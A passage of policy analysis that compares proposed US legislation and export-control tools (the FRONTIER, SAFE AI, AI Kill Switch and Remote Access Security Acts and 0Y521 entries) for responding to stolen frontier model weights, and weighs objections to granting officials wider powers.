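The original FRONTIER Act had a Republican lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, but he has not formally joined Trahan's revision. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, who published its outline with two Democrats on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

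The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the clearest provision on theft. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers would have to tell an under secretary of commerce about critical safety incidents, including unauthorised access to model weights even if no harm has followed. Civil penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Export law imposes no general duty to report such incidents, so BIS may now learn of a theft only when the developer chooses to report it. If the revised bill keeps this provision and reports reach BIS promptly, officials could begin writing to hosts and drafting a 0Y521 entry much sooner.

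The AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to report certain incidents, in this case to Homeland Security, and to preserve evidence. That evidence includes model weights and telemetry (automatic records of how a system ran), according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Investigators could use the telemetry to trace the intruder, and hosts could compare suspicious files with the preserved weights to find altered copies.

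If evaluators had already tested a model under the MONITOR or SAFE AI Act before a theft, officials would also know what the thief had obtained, instead of spending the first week finding out. In June, by contrast, Anthropic and the government were still arguing about how dangerous Fable 5 was after it had gone offline.

The emergency orders would be less useful, because they would go to the company that had lost the model. Under the July FRONTIER text, an order could restrict how a company develops, releases or internally uses a model. The order depends on a "catastrophic risk", which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines partly by scale, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One way to meet the definition is for the model to give help, beyond what is publicly available, with a chemical,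 biological, nuclear or cyber weapon. A stolen model might well qualify.

The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders, although Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. A halting order could make sense if the intruder was still inside the developer's network, or if the company was about to copy the weights to more data centres. Once the thief had left with the weights, the order would have the same weakness as the June letter.

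### The case against wider powers

One objection is that a control written quickly can be poorly defined, and researchers who cannot tell whether it covers their work may stop sharing that work with foreign colleagues. The 2020 entry was poorly defined even though BIS drew it narrowly. On the day it took effect, Akin Gump asked whether "geospatial" meant only images from satellites and surveillance aircraft, or also data from car sensors and even phone videos. The firm also asked whether most image-recognition programs could match an object from different angles, which would mean the fourth feature excluded very little. The danger to research is much smaller for an entry that names one stolen model than for one that describes a class of models.

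Developers of open-weight models have more reason to worry about a rule that requires approval before release, since it would not bind their Chinese competitors. Supporters can answer that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so only a review beforehand can change the outcome. That is a serious argument for testing, but it has little to do with theft, because the developer of a stolen model did not choose to release it.

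The June letter also made people wary of giving officials more discretion over single companies. In their letter to Lutnick, the four House members asked what "principled distinctions" the department drew between models, and whether it had tested them all against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still had not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders did not know which ones it covered. The Remote Access Security Act would add to this discretion by letting the Secretary decide which uses pose a serious risk without having to meet detailed criteria.

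The 0Y521 series has more checks than a private letter. Three departments have to agree to an entry, everyone can read it, and it ends after a year unless BIS publishes an extension. These checks add a few days, but the delay matters less once the thief has the file.

The strongest objection to new powers is that they would add little after a copy had gone abroad. Even a strict reporting duty starts only when the developer discovers the theft, and Google took about 19 months to learn of Linwei Ding's first uploads. The other powers would mostly bind American developers and cloud companies, which already have strong reasons to cooperate. The Remote Access Security Act would still help with a stolen model on a rented server, where BIS's current authority is doubtful.

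A duty to report stolen weights would be a small burden on developers and would not restrict research or open releases. But it could backfire if the same law let officials shut the developer down. A company that expected to lose its service after reporting a break-in would have a reason to investigate slowly or to describe the theft as a lesser incident. Congress could reduce that risk by specifying that a report of theft alone cannot justify an order against the company that made it.
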